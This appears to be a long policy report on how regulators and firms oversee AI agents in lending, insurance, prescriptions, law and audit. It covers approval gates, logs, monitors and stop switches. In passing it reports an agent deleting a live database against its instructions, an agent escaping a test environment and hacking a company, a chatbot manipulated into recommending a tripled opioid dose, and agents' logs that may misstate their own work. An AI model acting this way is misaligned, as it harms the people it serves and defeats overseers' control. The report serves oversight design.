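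The regulators left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance because they consider the technology novel and fast-changing. At a large American bank, the guidance would therefore apply to the score of 580 but not to the agent that obtained the score, wrote the refusal and paid out other people's loans, even though the agent would expose the bank to more risk.

The gap has a technical reason. A bank can validate a default model by comparing predicted defaults with actual ones, but an agent produces a series of actions, with no single estimate to compare with an outcome. Despite the exclusion, a bank using an agent must still operate safely, obey consumer credit law and give the applicant reasons for refusal, but it has to design its own tests.

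### Who may refuse medical care

American states have intervened more directly in health insurance. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows health insurers to use AI to review whether care is medically necessary, but bars the software from denying, delaying or modifying care on that ground. A physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical question must make that decision and consider the patient's own history and circumstances.

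Texas followed in September 2025 with a law that prohibits an automated system from making, "wholly or partly", an adverse determination, which is roughly a finding that care isn't necessary or appropriate. Insurers there may still use such systems for administrative support and to detect fraud. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each such denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement.

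These laws deliberately restrict software that refuses care but leave insurers largely free to let it approve care. A wrongful approval costs the insurer money, and the insurer can decide whether the saving in staff time is worth it. A wrongful denial harms the patient, who had no say in the choice of software. This reasoning fits lending less well, because a loan the applicant can't afford hurts her as well as the lender. A law that let software approve loans freely and refuse none would protect her from the misread £2,300 but not from an error that overstated her income.

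Many patients also fall outside the state laws. Federal law largely keeps states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans with insurance through work. Private Medicare plans, like those in the nH Predict lawsuit, are subject mainly to federal rules. In February 2024 the federal agency that runs Medicare told these plans that they may use software to predict how long a patient will need care after a hospital stay, but may not end the care based on the prediction alone and must consider the individual patient's condition.

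The effect of requiring a doctor to decide depends on how carefully the doctor reviews the case, and ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches without reading the files. Arizona's wording is meant to exclude this kind of review, and California's requirement that the reviewer consider the patient's own records should make it hard to defend. But none of the three states sets a minimum review time or a minimum share of errors that the doctor must catch. A regulator would have to look at an insurer's records to tell whether doctors made the decisions or just clicked to approve them.

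### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah, by contrast, has let software renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions, a step that normally needs a prescriber. A state office for AI policy can suspend particular rules for a company testing a product if the company accepts conditions and reporting requirements. In January 2026 the state announced such an agreement with Doctronic, the company behind the software. The patient pays $4, and the system checks her prescription history and asks about her health. If it finds no problem, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy.

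The system can renew only drugs that a clinician has already prescribed and that are on a list of about 190. The list excludes injections and controlled substances such as opioids and ADHD medicines. The system refers uncertain cases to a doctor. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before they go out, and after that the system can renew drugs in that class without approval for each case.

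If the doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, because the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3/n when n cases contain no errors. At that rate, 10,000 further renewals would contain 120 errors. Most would probably be harmless, but 250 cases are too few to rule out a rare and dangerous one, such as a missed interaction between two drugs. The calculation also assumes that the reviewing doctors notice every mistake, which is optimistic because reviewers tend to miss errors when they are rare.

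The evidence Doctronic brought to the trial came from urgent care, not prescription renewals. In its own study of 500 urgent care consultations, the company found that its AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of cases and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Agreement on treatment is more relevant to renewals, but urgent care patients describe a new complaint, whereas a renewal goes wrong when the patient doesn't mention something that has changed since the last prescription.

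In March 2026 the security company Mindgard reported that it had manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot into recommending a tripled dose of OxyContin, an opioid. The Utah system's list of excluded medicines would have blocked a renewal of that drug even if the same manipulation had worked on its model. A similar attack using a permitted drug, such as one for blood pressure, would have to get past the check against the existing prescription.

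### What American lawyers may delegate

Each US state licenses its own lawyers, but most base their conduct rules on a model written by the American Bar Association (ABA). The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, explains how those rules apply to generative AI. It isn't binding, though courts and state bars often follow such opinions.

The opinion requires a lawyer to understand what a tool can and can't do, protect clients' secrets, check what she files in court and charge only reasonable fees. She needs a client's informed consent before she enters the client's information into a tool that learns from its inputs, and a standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough. If AI helps her finish a document in fifteen minutes, she may bill for those minutes and the time she spends reviewing the result, but not for the hours the work used to take.

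Under the opinion, how much checking lawyers need to do depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who wants software to summarise a large set of contracts, for example, can first test it on a smaller set she has reviewed by hand. If it proves accurate, she needn't read every contract in the full set. She may not rely on the software alone to advise a client, negotiate a claim or do other work that calls for her own judgement.

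The ban on unattended negotiation already covers one obvious use of an agent. Little else in the opinion concerns software that acts, because the ABA issued it when most lawyers used AI to produce text. The duty to supervise is easy to apply to agents. Lawyers must already make reasonable efforts to ensure that assistants and outside suppliers act in line with the lawyers' own obligations, and the ABA extends this to AI tools. The duty to check output is harder to apply. A lawyer can correct a draft email before she sends it, but she can't undo the disclosure if an agent has already told the other side how little her client would accept.

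Later proposals still focus on AI output. In 2026 a committee of the State Bar of California consulted on changes to the state's conduct rules that would require lawyers to independently review and verify any AI output they use for a client. That would help with invented citations, but requiring lawyers to approve each outgoing message would help more with an agent that has access to a lawyer's email or a court's filing system.

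### Garfield.Law's conditions

In May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, the first law firm to deliver its services through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Its system can write a polite reminder, a formal letter threatening a claim, the claim itself and documents for the hearing.

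Before authorising the firm, the SRA sought assurances about how it would check quality, keep clients' information confidential, avoid conflicts of interest and deal with invented material. Under the resulting arrangements:

- the system takes a step only when the client has approved it;
- it doesn't propose case law, because the risk of invented citations is high there;
- named solicitors remain accountable for everything it produces;
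- the firm must carry the same minimum insurance as any other.

Client approval and a solicitor's review catch different errors. A builder who is owed £4,000 knows whether the customer has paid and whether the invoice is right, so he can catch factual errors that a solicitor would miss. He probably can't tell whether the claim names the correct company as defendant or asks for the right interest. To catch legal errors like these, one of the firm's founders, a solicitor, checked every output at first, and the firm planned to check only samples later.

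The ban on case law barely restricts Garfield, since small debt claims seldom depend on precedent, but a firm that handled appeals could hardly accept it. The SRA's approval is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat an AI firm with more complex work. It shows that the SRA found Garfield acceptable because the service is narrow, the sum at stake is capped, and a solicitor is responsible for the result.

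Garfield is also in a similar position to a company with a financial agent. Only authorised people and firms may conduct litigation for others in England, so a technology company would also need authorisation before its agent could run clients' court claims.

### Audit evidence and the auditor's signature

An audit involves a lot of checking and ends in one opinion, and software can do much more of the checking than of forming the opinion. Suppose an audit firm examines the lender's annual accounts, which include an estimate of how many loans will go bad. An agent could open thousands of loan files, compare each payslip with the income on record, list the differences and draft a summary. It might well find our applicant's £2,300. An auditor working by hand would look at a sample and probably never see her file.

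When a firm audits a UK company, the law requires an individual, called the senior statutory auditor, to sign the report in her own name on the firm's behalf. Auditing standards from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK audit regulator, make her responsible for the quality of the whole engagement. Before she signs, she must be satisfied that the team has enough suitable evidence to support the audit opinion.

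The audit engagement partner doesn't have to review every working paper herself. The standards direct her attention to significant matters and judgements, and other team members can review the rest. An agent could therefore take hundreds of small steps without her approval, as a junior auditor does now. The file must still let an experienced auditor with no connection to the engagement understand what the team did and concluded. It must also record who did the work and who reviewed it. If an agent did the work, a later reader would learn very little from the name of the person who started the agent, so the firm would want to keep the agent's instructions and log as well.

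The FRC issued its first guidance on AI in audit in June 2025, with an illustrative example of a tool and advice on documenting one. Alongside it, the FRC reviewed how the six largest audit firms approve new technology. It found that the firms generally didn't formally monitor how their automated tools affected audit quality. They could say how many audits used a tool, for example, but not whether it improved those audits. A partner at such a firm who relies on an agent's work when signing an audit is therefore relying on a test done before the tool was released.

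ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, lists the risks for firms that use agents in *Can AI agents create regulatory compliance risks?* (2026), which draws on the UK regulators' joint paper. One is what the regulators call the "many hands problem". The model's developer, the company that builds a product on it and the firm that uses the product each control part of the system, so it is hard to tell whose mistake caused an error. The firm using the agent is still legally responsible for compliance. Kate Jones, chief executive of the regulators' forum, described the underlying difficulty as agents working faster than people can check them. The regulators' suggested remedies, which ICAEW repeats, include traceable logs and points where a person must approve the next step.

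Accountants' ethical rules also prohibit an auditor from taking on management responsibilities for a company it audits, which include authorising the company's transactions. The international ethics code, on which ICAEW bases its own, applies this rule whether the auditor acts through its staff or through technology. The lender's audit firm could use an agent to test whether loans went to the right accounts, but it could not run the agent that approves the payments. Having its own staff approve each payment wouldn't help, because the firm would still be checking its own decisions.

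### Where regulators allow action without approval each time

| Field | What software may do without approval for each case | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| UK consumer lending | Approve or refuse a loan | Reviewing a refusal, if the applicant asks |
| US brokerage | Send individual messages under supervision | Approving most communications to more than 25 retail investors |
| Health insurance in California | Approve care | Denying, delaying or modifying care as medically unnecessary |
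| Prescriptions in Utah's trial | Renew a listed drug, after the first 250 renewals in its class | New prescriptions and excluded drugs |
| Debt claims at Garfield.Law | Prepare letters and court documents | Each step, which the client approves |
| UK audit | Gather and test evidence | Significant judgements and the signed report |

In several of these cases, an earlier human decision takes the place of approving each action. A Utah patient's doctor has already chosen the drug being renewed. A bank customer who lets an agent pay bills of up to £200 has approved those payments as a group. The lawyer with the large set of contracts has tested the software on some of them herself. Garfield's clients have decided to pursue a debt, but that decision doesn't cover the later steps in a claim, because each one can add costs or commit them to a version of events.

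It also matters who a mistake would harm. California lets software approve treatment, where a mistake costs the insurer money, but only clinicians may deny it, since a wrong denial leaves a patient without care. An auditor's opinion affects investors and lenders who never meet her, and they rely on it partly because a named person has put her licence at risk by signing it.

UK lending is an exception, because the software refuses our applicant before anyone has considered her application, and the refusal harms her more than it harms the lender. The difference is partly historical, since lenders used scorecards for decades before anyone worried about AI. Having a person read every file would also make small loans more expensive. The law instead gives her remedies after the decision. The lender must tell her the decision was automated and let her contest it, and she can complain to an independent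 ombudsman. These remedies help her only if she asks for a review and the reviewer opens the payslip.

Of the regimes in the table, only Utah's ties the software's autonomy to a set number of reviewed cases. The others mostly set limits by type of action, and the software's measured error rate doesn't change those limits. The lender could voluntarily copy Utah by having officers check the first 250 files of each document type before the agent decides alone. But even if the officers found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, which means up to 60 wrong files a month at 5,000 monthly applications.

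## How oversight of agent actions is designed

Regulators mostly hold a lender responsible for its agent but leave the lender to decide where the agent must stop. Since reviewers miss many errors, a sensible design limits how much they have to review. It removes powers the agent doesn't need and requires staff approval only for the remaining actions that could do lasting harm.

### A register and an identity for each agent

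The lender first needs a list of the agents it runs. *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), advice to financial institutions from the law firm Skadden, recommends a central inventory of AI. The entry for the loan agent would give its purpose, supplier, model version, tools and limits, and name an employee with the authority to change it or switch it off as its owner. In its draft guidance of June 2026, the FSB recommends that staff who helped build a system should not monitor it after launch. People who developed the loan agent may be slow to conclude that it doesn't work.

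A register lists only the agents that someone has declared. An employee could connect her own agent to her work email, or a supplier could add one to software the lender already uses, without declaring it. The FSB therefore wants firms to watch for "shadow AI", which is AI that staff use without the firm's approval.

Each agent also needs its own identity, with a login that no employee shares. If the loan agent used an officer's login, the records would attribute the agent's thousands of daily tool calls to her, and the lender couldn't cut off the agent without locking her out too. A separate identity shows which agent acted but not who started it, so the lender should also record the person or program behind each run.

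The lender also has to look for accounts that don't belong to a real person. The FSB describes a test scenario, written by a UK group of firms and authorities, in which an attacker uses AI agents to create staff accounts and then commits fraud through them.

### Permissions and forbidden actions

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. The FSB extends this to any sub-agents the agent starts, and suggests access rights that change with the situation. Each run of the loan agent could open only the file it was started for, so a mistyped reference number would produce an error instead of another person's bank statements.

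Least privilege can't prevent harm that an agent does with access it needs. An agent that pays out loans needs access to the payment system, so it could send £8,000 to the wrong account. One of the FSB's suggestions is to keep agents out of payment systems, so that the agent prepares the payment and a person executes it.

The Taiwanese news report *全球金融監管緊盯 AI 金融穩定委員會敲定 12 項準則嚴控自主代理風險* (葉, 2026) says the FSB's final guidance also introduces "least agency", which it describes as giving an agent the minimum authority and access for its task. That sounds much like least privilege. OWASP, a non-profit whose lists of security risks the FSB recommends, uses the term more broadly to mean that an agent shouldn't make choices when the task requires none. For example, comparing a score with 600 doesn't require a language model.

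The lender then sorts the remaining actions into those the agent may take alone, those that need approval and those it may never take. Nobody can predict every tool call, so the lender should forbid any action it has not yet classified. Ordinary software has to enforce these rules, because an agent can ignore written instructions. PocketOS had told its coding agent in writing never to run irreversible commands unasked, and the agent still deleted the live database.

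In designing oversight, what an agent's actions could do matters more than how advanced its software is. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, notes in a framework for its examiners that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. The framework covers the agents that American regulators left out of their guidance on model risk. However, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that it sets no new expectations for banks, so they can't treat it as a rulebook. (Following an executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.)

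A list of single actions also doesn't cover harm that comes from combining them, as when an agent puts private records in a report it is allowed to send. The lender can add rules about sequences. For example, once an agent has opened the applicant's bank statements, a rule could bar it from sending attachments to anyone but her for the rest of that run.

### Six forms of human oversight

The FSB's draft describes six common ways for people to oversee AI:

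| Form | What people do | FSB's example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision | Approving a health insurance claim | Staff can't keep up, or stop reading |
| AI-in-the-loop | Respond to alerts from software that watches the AI | Automated alerts about performance | Staff see only what the software flags |
| Human-on-the-loop | Check at intervals or step in when necessary | A chatbot passes frustrated customers to staff | The harm may come first |
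| Human-in-command | Set the AI's limits and decide how much autonomy it gets | Highly autonomous systems, such as agents | Nobody checks individual cases |
| Stop switch | Halt the AI or reduce what it can do | Disabling a trading algorithm | It doesn't undo earlier actions |
| Contestability | Hear appeals and correct results | A customer appeals against a refused loan | Few people appeal |

The FSB thinks approval of every decision might suit work where accuracy matters more than speed. For the lender, that fits refusals better than requests for a missing payslip. An officer can supervise those requests from a distance because a mistaken one does little harm. This kind of supervision often depends on the software reporting low confidence in its own output, which wouldn't help the applicant if the agent misread £3,200 as £2,300 and reported high confidence.

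Human-in-command covers questions about the system as a whole, such as whether the agent may refuse loans at all. AI-in-the-loop becomes useful when a firm uses more AI than its staff can watch. The lender could combine all six forms of oversight on a single loan. The FSB also suggests setting triggers in advance for switching between them, for instance when performance drops.

The FSB considers oversight meaningful only if people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Firms probably neglect incentive the most. For example, an officer whose bonus depends on files processed per hour earns less when she takes the time to check a payslip.

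### What the FSB changed in October

The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and that the FSB wants more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses. The draft had already suggested approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside an agent's original scope, so the final version mostly changes the emphasis. But it makes it harder for a bank to argue that general limits are enough for an agent that pays out loans.

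According to Reuters, the FSB strengthened its advice after feedback on the draft and because more firms want to use agents. Policymakers had also become more worried about AI systems getting past safeguards. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

The FSB also dropped its advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The draft had recommended that firms adapt their human resources controls to agents as the number of agents grew. According to Reuters, the final version instead warns firms that agents reason differently from people and may interpret goals in ways nobody intended.

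Comparing agents to employees is partly useful, since a firm should remove an agent's access when it retires the agent, as it does when an employee leaves. But the comparison also encourages managers to expect an agent to behave like a person. A new loan officer who found a salary of £3,200 in the bank statements and £2,300 on the payslip would probably ask somebody about the difference. She could also lose her job for getting it wrong, and would make the mistake on only one file at a time, while an agent could repeat it across many files at once.

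葉 lists four levels of oversight in the final version and leaves out the stop switch and contestability. This classification is tidier because a firm needs a way to stop an agent and a way to hear appeals whichever of the four levels it chooses.

### Limits for the loan agent

The lender's list might look like this (the figures are illustrative):

| Action | Can the lender reverse it? | Limit | Approval rule | Log entry |
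|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the application | Nothing to reverse | One file per run | None needed | File number, pages opened, time |
| Ask for a document | No, but it can send a correction | Three messages | None needed if the agent uses a set template | Recipient and full text |
| Search the credit bureau | Only partly | One search | None needed once the applicant has consented | Her consent and the bureau's reply |
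| Record monthly income | Yes, if the old value survives | 5% difference between sources | Officer approves if the form, payslip and bank statements differ by more | All three figures and the page each came from |
| Refuse the loan | Only partly | No minimum amount | Officer approves | Score, reasons, officer and time spent |
| Offer the loan | Only partly | £5,000 | Officer approves larger loans | Terms and affordability calculation |
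| Pay out the loan | Often not | £15,000, and £250,000 a day for loans no officer has approved | Second officer approves loans over £15,000 | Amount, account and who approved it |
| Delete a record or change its own permissions | Often not | Zero | Forbidden | The attempt, with an alert to the owner |

The income rule helps our applicant. She entered £3,200 on the form and her bank statements show the same amount, but the agent read £2,300 on the payslip. That is 28% lower, so the run stops until an officer has looked at the documents. A limit on payments would not have flagged her file, because refusing a loan involves no payment. Controls that protect applicants therefore have to cover different actions from those that protect the lender's money.

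Ordinary software outside the model should compare the income figures from different sources, because the model might dismiss a difference as a bonus. The comparison cannot detect an error that all the sources share. If an applicant mistyped her income on the form and her payslip were missing, only the bank statements could reveal the mistake.

If nobody responds to an approval request, the agent should wait. Each approval should cover one exact amount and one account, and lapse if either changes. The daily limit is there because a fault that repeats small payments can cost as much as one large mistake. With the loan numbers assumed in the next table and an average of £3,000, loans of up to £5,000 would total about £216,000 on an ordinary day, so a limit of £250,000 would stop such a fault fairly early.

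Two-person authorisation works well only if the second person checks independently, and the agent must never count as one of the two. Suppose each officer catches 60% of wrong payments. One officer misses 40 of every 100, and two who work independently miss 16. If the second trusts the first and catches only 20% of what the first missed, they miss 32. The lender could make the second check more independent by having the second officer type in the account number from the applicant's bank statement before she sees the one the agent used.

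### How many reviews the gates create

The lender can estimate how much work reviews will take before it sets the triggers. Assume it receives 240 applications a day, and the agent proposes to refuse 96 and approve 144. Half of the approved loans exceed £5,000 and about 14 exceed £15,000. Income figures disagree in 8% of files. An officer needs ten minutes to review a refusal, because she has to read the file, and three minutes for anything else.

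| Gate | Reviews a day, strict triggers | Reviews a day, looser triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 96 (all) | 24 (scores within 40 points of the threshold) |
| Disagreeing income figures | 19 | 19 |
| First approval of a loan | 72 (over £5,000) | 14 (over £15,000) |
| Second approval of a loan | 14 (over £15,000) | 14 (over £15,000) |
| Total | 201 | 71 |
| Time needed | 21 hours | 6 hours |

One officer who can review for about six and a half hours a day could handle the looser triggers, except for two-person authorisation, which needs a second person. The strict triggers require just over three officers. Reading all 240 files would take 40 hours, or about six officers, so even the strict triggers save nearly half of the work.

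Most of the difference between the two versions comes from 72 refusals a day that nobody reads under the looser triggers. If 2% of those refusals were wrong, about 30 people a month would be denied loans they should have received. Their refusals would also be automated decisions, which carry legal duties. Our applicant's file would go to an officer under either version because a score of 580 is within 40 points of the threshold. Someone whose score fell from 640 to 540 because of an error in her recorded debts would get a review only under the strict triggers.

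For applicants, relaxing the review of refusals is a worse way to save time than dropping the payment reviews. A lender short of staff might still be tempted to do it first, because it saves much more time.

### The audit trail

The audit trail lets an officer, an auditor or a court reconstruct what happened. The FSB's draft suggests recording the data and tools an agent used, its reasoning for each choice, and the outcome, including what the agent counted as success. This last item helps reviewers spot misunderstood goals. For example, if an agent refused an application and recorded "queue cleared" as its success, it was probably pursuing something other than a correct decision.

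The lender should keep the agent's explanations separate from the facts that ordinary software recorded. The harness reliably records that the agent opened the payslip at 10:42 and sent 2,300 to the scoring program, but the agent's statement that it "verified the applicant's income" is text a model generated and may be false. The log also has to be stored where the agent can't change or delete it, because a malfunctioning agent could otherwise erase the evidence of what went wrong.

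At about twenty tool calls per application, the lender would add 100,000 entries a month to the log, so staff will mostly read it after something has gone wrong. The log can help them find other cases of the same error, though it doesn't prevent the first one. If the agent misread our applicant's payslip because of an unusual layout, the lender can search for every file with the same layout and reopen those applications. Because the log contains a lot of personal data, the lender also needs to restrict who can read it and decide when to delete it.

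### Live monitoring

Monitoring software reads the log as the agent works and looks for unusual patterns. The FSB highlights tool use, because an agent that queries databases it doesn't need, or opens more customer records than the task requires, may have gone beyond its job. A normal loan run opens one file and makes about twenty tool calls, so the lender could pause any run that tries to open a second file or makes more than fifty calls.

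Other faults show up only in totals. If the agent normally refuses 96 of 240 applications a day, chance alone will vary that number with a standard deviation of about eight. An alert set at three standard deviations above normal would go off at about 119 refusals, so a fault that turned five approvals a day into refusals would seldom trigger it. Over a month of 5,000 applications, that fault would wrongly refuse about 104 people. This is about three standard deviations for the month, so the lender might notice after four weeks. Reviewers can find small faults more easily by rereading a random sample of files.

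A language model can also act as the monitor and judge things that a fixed rule can't, such as whether an email promises an applicant a loan. The automatic checker that blocked 89% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's test did far better than the human testers, which is a strong argument for using one. The main difficulty in daily use is false alarms. Suppose 100 of the lender's 100,000 monthly tool calls are harmful and the monitor catches 89 of them. If it also flags 1% of the harmless calls, it produces 999 false alarms. Staff would then see about 52 alerts each working day, more than nine in ten of them false, and would soon learn to dismiss them.

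The lender can reduce the number of false alarms by using simple rules wherever they work and the model only for the few actions that reach someone outside the company. A false alarm is less disruptive if the monitor sends the agent back to check a document than if it interrupts an officer.

Like any checking agent, the monitor needs the original payslip, not just the agent's summary. It also depends on the agent's actions and written reasoning, which the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) are becoming a less reliable guide to frontier models. The FSB accepts that machines may do most of the monitoring but holds that people and institutions remain ultimately accountable.

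### Stopping an agent and falling back on staff

The FSB's draft includes graduated stop switches, in which a system hands work back to people step by step. The lender could have one control that blocks payments, another that blocks everything leaving the firm and a third that withdraws all of the agent's access. Officers will use the payment block more readily if it doesn't halt the whole business.

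The switch can't stop very fast damage. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, so only a gate or a missing permission could have prevented this. A slower fault also continues while people react. An agent that makes 100,000 tool calls a month makes about ten a minute during working hours. If the lender needs 20 minutes to notice a problem, reach the owner and withdraw access, the agent will make about 200 more calls and pay out about six more loans.

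Stephen T, an individual respondent to the FSB's draft, wanted the final text to require firms to design, measure and test deactivation for high-risk agents. His proposal includes a target time from the decision to stop until the agent is fully off. This is a good idea, because a firm that has never timed its stop switch doesn't know whether it takes two minutes or two hours. The test should also show what happens to unfinished work. An agent may be stopped after it has paid out a loan but before it has recorded the payment, and an officer who takes over the file might pay it again.

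Once the agent is off, staff have to do its work. The three or so officers who handle the strict triggers could read about 117 of the day's 240 files, so the backlog would grow by about 123 files a day. They may also have forgotten how to do parts of the job. 葉 reports that the final guidance warns of deskilling, the loss of professional skills among staff who rely too heavily on AI. The lender could switch the agent off for one planned day a quarter and have officers process new applications from the start. This would show how long the backlog takes to clear and whether officers can still check affordability by hand.

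### An appeal that reopens the evidence

An appeal lets a loan applicant correct a mistake that everyone at the lender missed. It works only if she can recognise the mistake, so the refusal letter should state the income figure the lender used.

The lender should give the appeal to an officer who didn't approve the refusal, and have her work out the income from the documents before she sees the agent's figure. When an appeal succeeds, the lender should also check other files for the same fault. It can't rely on appeals to measure its error rate, because most people who are refused will try elsewhere instead of appealing.

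### How firms check the reviewers

The FSB recommends looking for staff who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes, which it calls rubber-stamping, and for staff who override the agent often enough to suggest that it is faulty. Neither pattern proves that there is a problem.

Comparing officers is more informative if the lender assigns files at random. If one officer overrides 4% of refusals and another 0.2% over several thousand similar files, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A third officer can then reread a sample from both to see whose decisions are more accurate.

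Timing each review helps identify an officer who approves files too fast to have read them, but she can also leave a file open without reading it. It is better to record whether she opened the payslip and whether her speed changes during the day. A burst of approvals just before five o'clock suggests that the queue is too long.

The most direct check is to plant errors and count how many of them the officers catch. The lender could add five false cases a day to the 201 real reviews, each with an income figure that doesn't match the payslip. After 20 working days it would have 100 results. If officers caught 60, the true catch rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. For a single officer with 30 planted cases, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way, which is too wide for ranking staff or setting bonuses.

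Planted cases have to resemble real mistakes, or officers will learn to spot them. Software must also stop planted cases from reaching a real applicant or bureau. Staff should know that the tests exist, but not which files are planted. Knowing this may make them more careful, which could make the measured rate slightly better than it would be without tests, but the lender would welcome the extra care.

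Planted errors measure only what officers miss. To find out how often officers override correct decisions, the lender needs someone to review a sample of their overrides. The FSB suggests using records of overrides to improve the AI system. That is sensible after this review, but without it the lender could train its agent to repeat the officers' mistakes.

### Widening autonomy in stages

A cautious lender gives its agent more freedom as evidence builds up. The stages might be:

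| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Process copies of live files, with no effect outside the test system | No serious error in 3,000 files |
| Full approval | Act outside the lender only after an officer approves each step | Officers rarely need to correct it and catch most planted errors |
| Strict gates | Act alone except at the strict triggers | Three months of random rechecks find very few wrong decisions |
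| Looser gates | Act alone except at the looser triggers | The same results, for as long as it stays at this stage |

The evidence is weaker than it looks if reviewers miss errors. When they find none in n files, and they catch a share d of the errors that exist, the upper 95% limit on the true error rate is roughly

3 / (n × d)

If reviewers find no bad files in a random sample of 3,000, the lender can be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below 0.1%, provided the reviewers catch every error. If they catch only 60% of errors, that limit rises to about 0.17%, or eight bad files a month at 5,000 applications a month. The lender therefore has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch before it can interpret their findings about the agent.

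Shadow running also misses some problems. Applicants never see the agent's messages, so the lender learns little about how it handles replies from people who are confused or angry. When the agent and an officer disagree, somebody has to find out which was right. If both misread the same payslip in the same way, comparing their decisions won't reveal the error.

The lender should choose the stage of oversight separately for each action. Three months of faultless document requests do not justify letting the agent make payments, and some actions may stay at full approval permanently. The lender should also move the agent back a stage when something important changes, such as the model version, the tools it can use or the kinds of document it receives. Suppliers sometimes update a model without being asked, so the lender needs a contract that gives it notice and time to rerun its tests. The FSB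 advises firms to ask suppliers what human oversight they provide when they release an update.

Most of the savings come at the later stages, which puts pressure on managers to move to them early. Someone whose budget doesn't benefit should decide when to move.

### Singapore's framework and the case against detailed rules

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework covers every industry and advises organisations to limit an agent's risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable for it, build in technical controls, and give users the information and training to use it responsibly.

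Singapore's guidance, like the FSB's, is voluntary and recommends points at which a person must approve an action. It is more specific about where those points should be, naming high-stakes actions, irreversible ones such as payments, and unusual behaviour. The FSB's draft suggested human approval for transactions above a certain value. A £4,000 loan falls below the lender's value limit, but the payment is as irreversible as a larger one. Under Singapore's criteria, the lender would need a good reason to make the payment without human approval, such as having checked that the account belongs to the applicant.

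Neither document specifies what a firm's limits should be, and much of the industry prefers this. JPMorgan Chase said in its comments that it strongly agreed with the FSB's approach, and GFMA (2026), a trade association for large banks and other capital markets firms, also welcomed the draft. Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants lighter oversight of low-risk uses of AI. She chairs the FSB committee to which firms addressed their comments.

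British firms have been less comfortable with general principles. UK Finance (2025), which represents banks and payment companies, told the UK's regulators that it was unclear how existing principles, including those on human oversight and liability, applied to agents. Members of TheCityUK, another industry body, disagreed about the remedy. Some wanted non-binding examples for particular uses, while others wanted further clarification only where evidence showed a clearly defined problem.

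Better Markets, an American non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects to the voluntary approach. In its response to the FSB, it warned that a menu of optional practices could become a document that "validates whatever an institution was already doing". Firms choose which practices to adopt, and they have a commercial reason to move fast.

Both sides have a point, because they mean different kinds of rule. A regulator that required approval for every payment above £5,000 would burden a mortgage lender, for which that is a tiny sum, and would not help people who are refused small loans. But a regulator could let each firm set its own limits and still require evidence that they work, such as the share of planted errors that are caught, the time needed to stop an agent and the results of random rechecks. A careful firm would already have these figures, unlike one that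 had merely copied the FSB's list into its policy.

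## Who bears the loss and how insurers treat these uses

Suppose the lender's agent approves the £8,000 loan but pays it into a stranger's account. The applicant never received the money, so she owes nothing, and the lender has lost £8,000. English law lets the lender reclaim a mistaken payment unless the stranger has spent the money in good faith. If that fails, the lender can try to recover the loss from its software supplier or its insurer.

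When a lender wrongly rejects 300 applicants because of a faulty score, the applicants bear the loss first, and the lender pays only if they can force it to.

### Claims by refused applicants

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on liability for AI harms under English law. Its starting point is that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be liable, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). A contract between the parties will usually determine who pays. Without one, the claimant generally has to prove negligence. The statement isn't binding, though Mills & Reeve expects it to influence judges (*FutureProof*, 2026).

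A refused loan applicant has a weak claim in negligence. A lender doesn't normally owe anyone a loan, and English courts seldom award damages in negligence for purely financial loss unless the defendant took on responsibility towards the claimant. She would have a stronger claim under data protection law, which requires accurate data and allows compensation, or under discrimination law if the score disadvantaged a protected group.

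People in Germany have sued credit bureaus under data protection law, with mixed results. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a regional court ordered a bureau to pay €3,000 to a woman whom several banks had refused small consumer loans. The court presumed that the banks had relied on her score because they had paid for it, and the bureau offered no evidence that they hadn't. She had asked for at least €5,000 and lost on several other points, so she had to pay three quarters of the costs of the case. IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* reports that the Bremen Regional Court awarded a man €1,000 in a similar case.

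Higher courts have been less receptive. In a preliminary order, *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), the appeal court OLG Nürnberg held that a mere possibility that the score influenced the decision isn't enough. OLG Bamberg, the appeal court above Bayreuth's, ruled similarly in *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), finding that creating or sending a score doesn't by itself breach the ban on automated decisions. A lender that automatically refuses everyone scoring below 600 has a weaker defence than a bureau, because it can't argue that somebody else made the decision.

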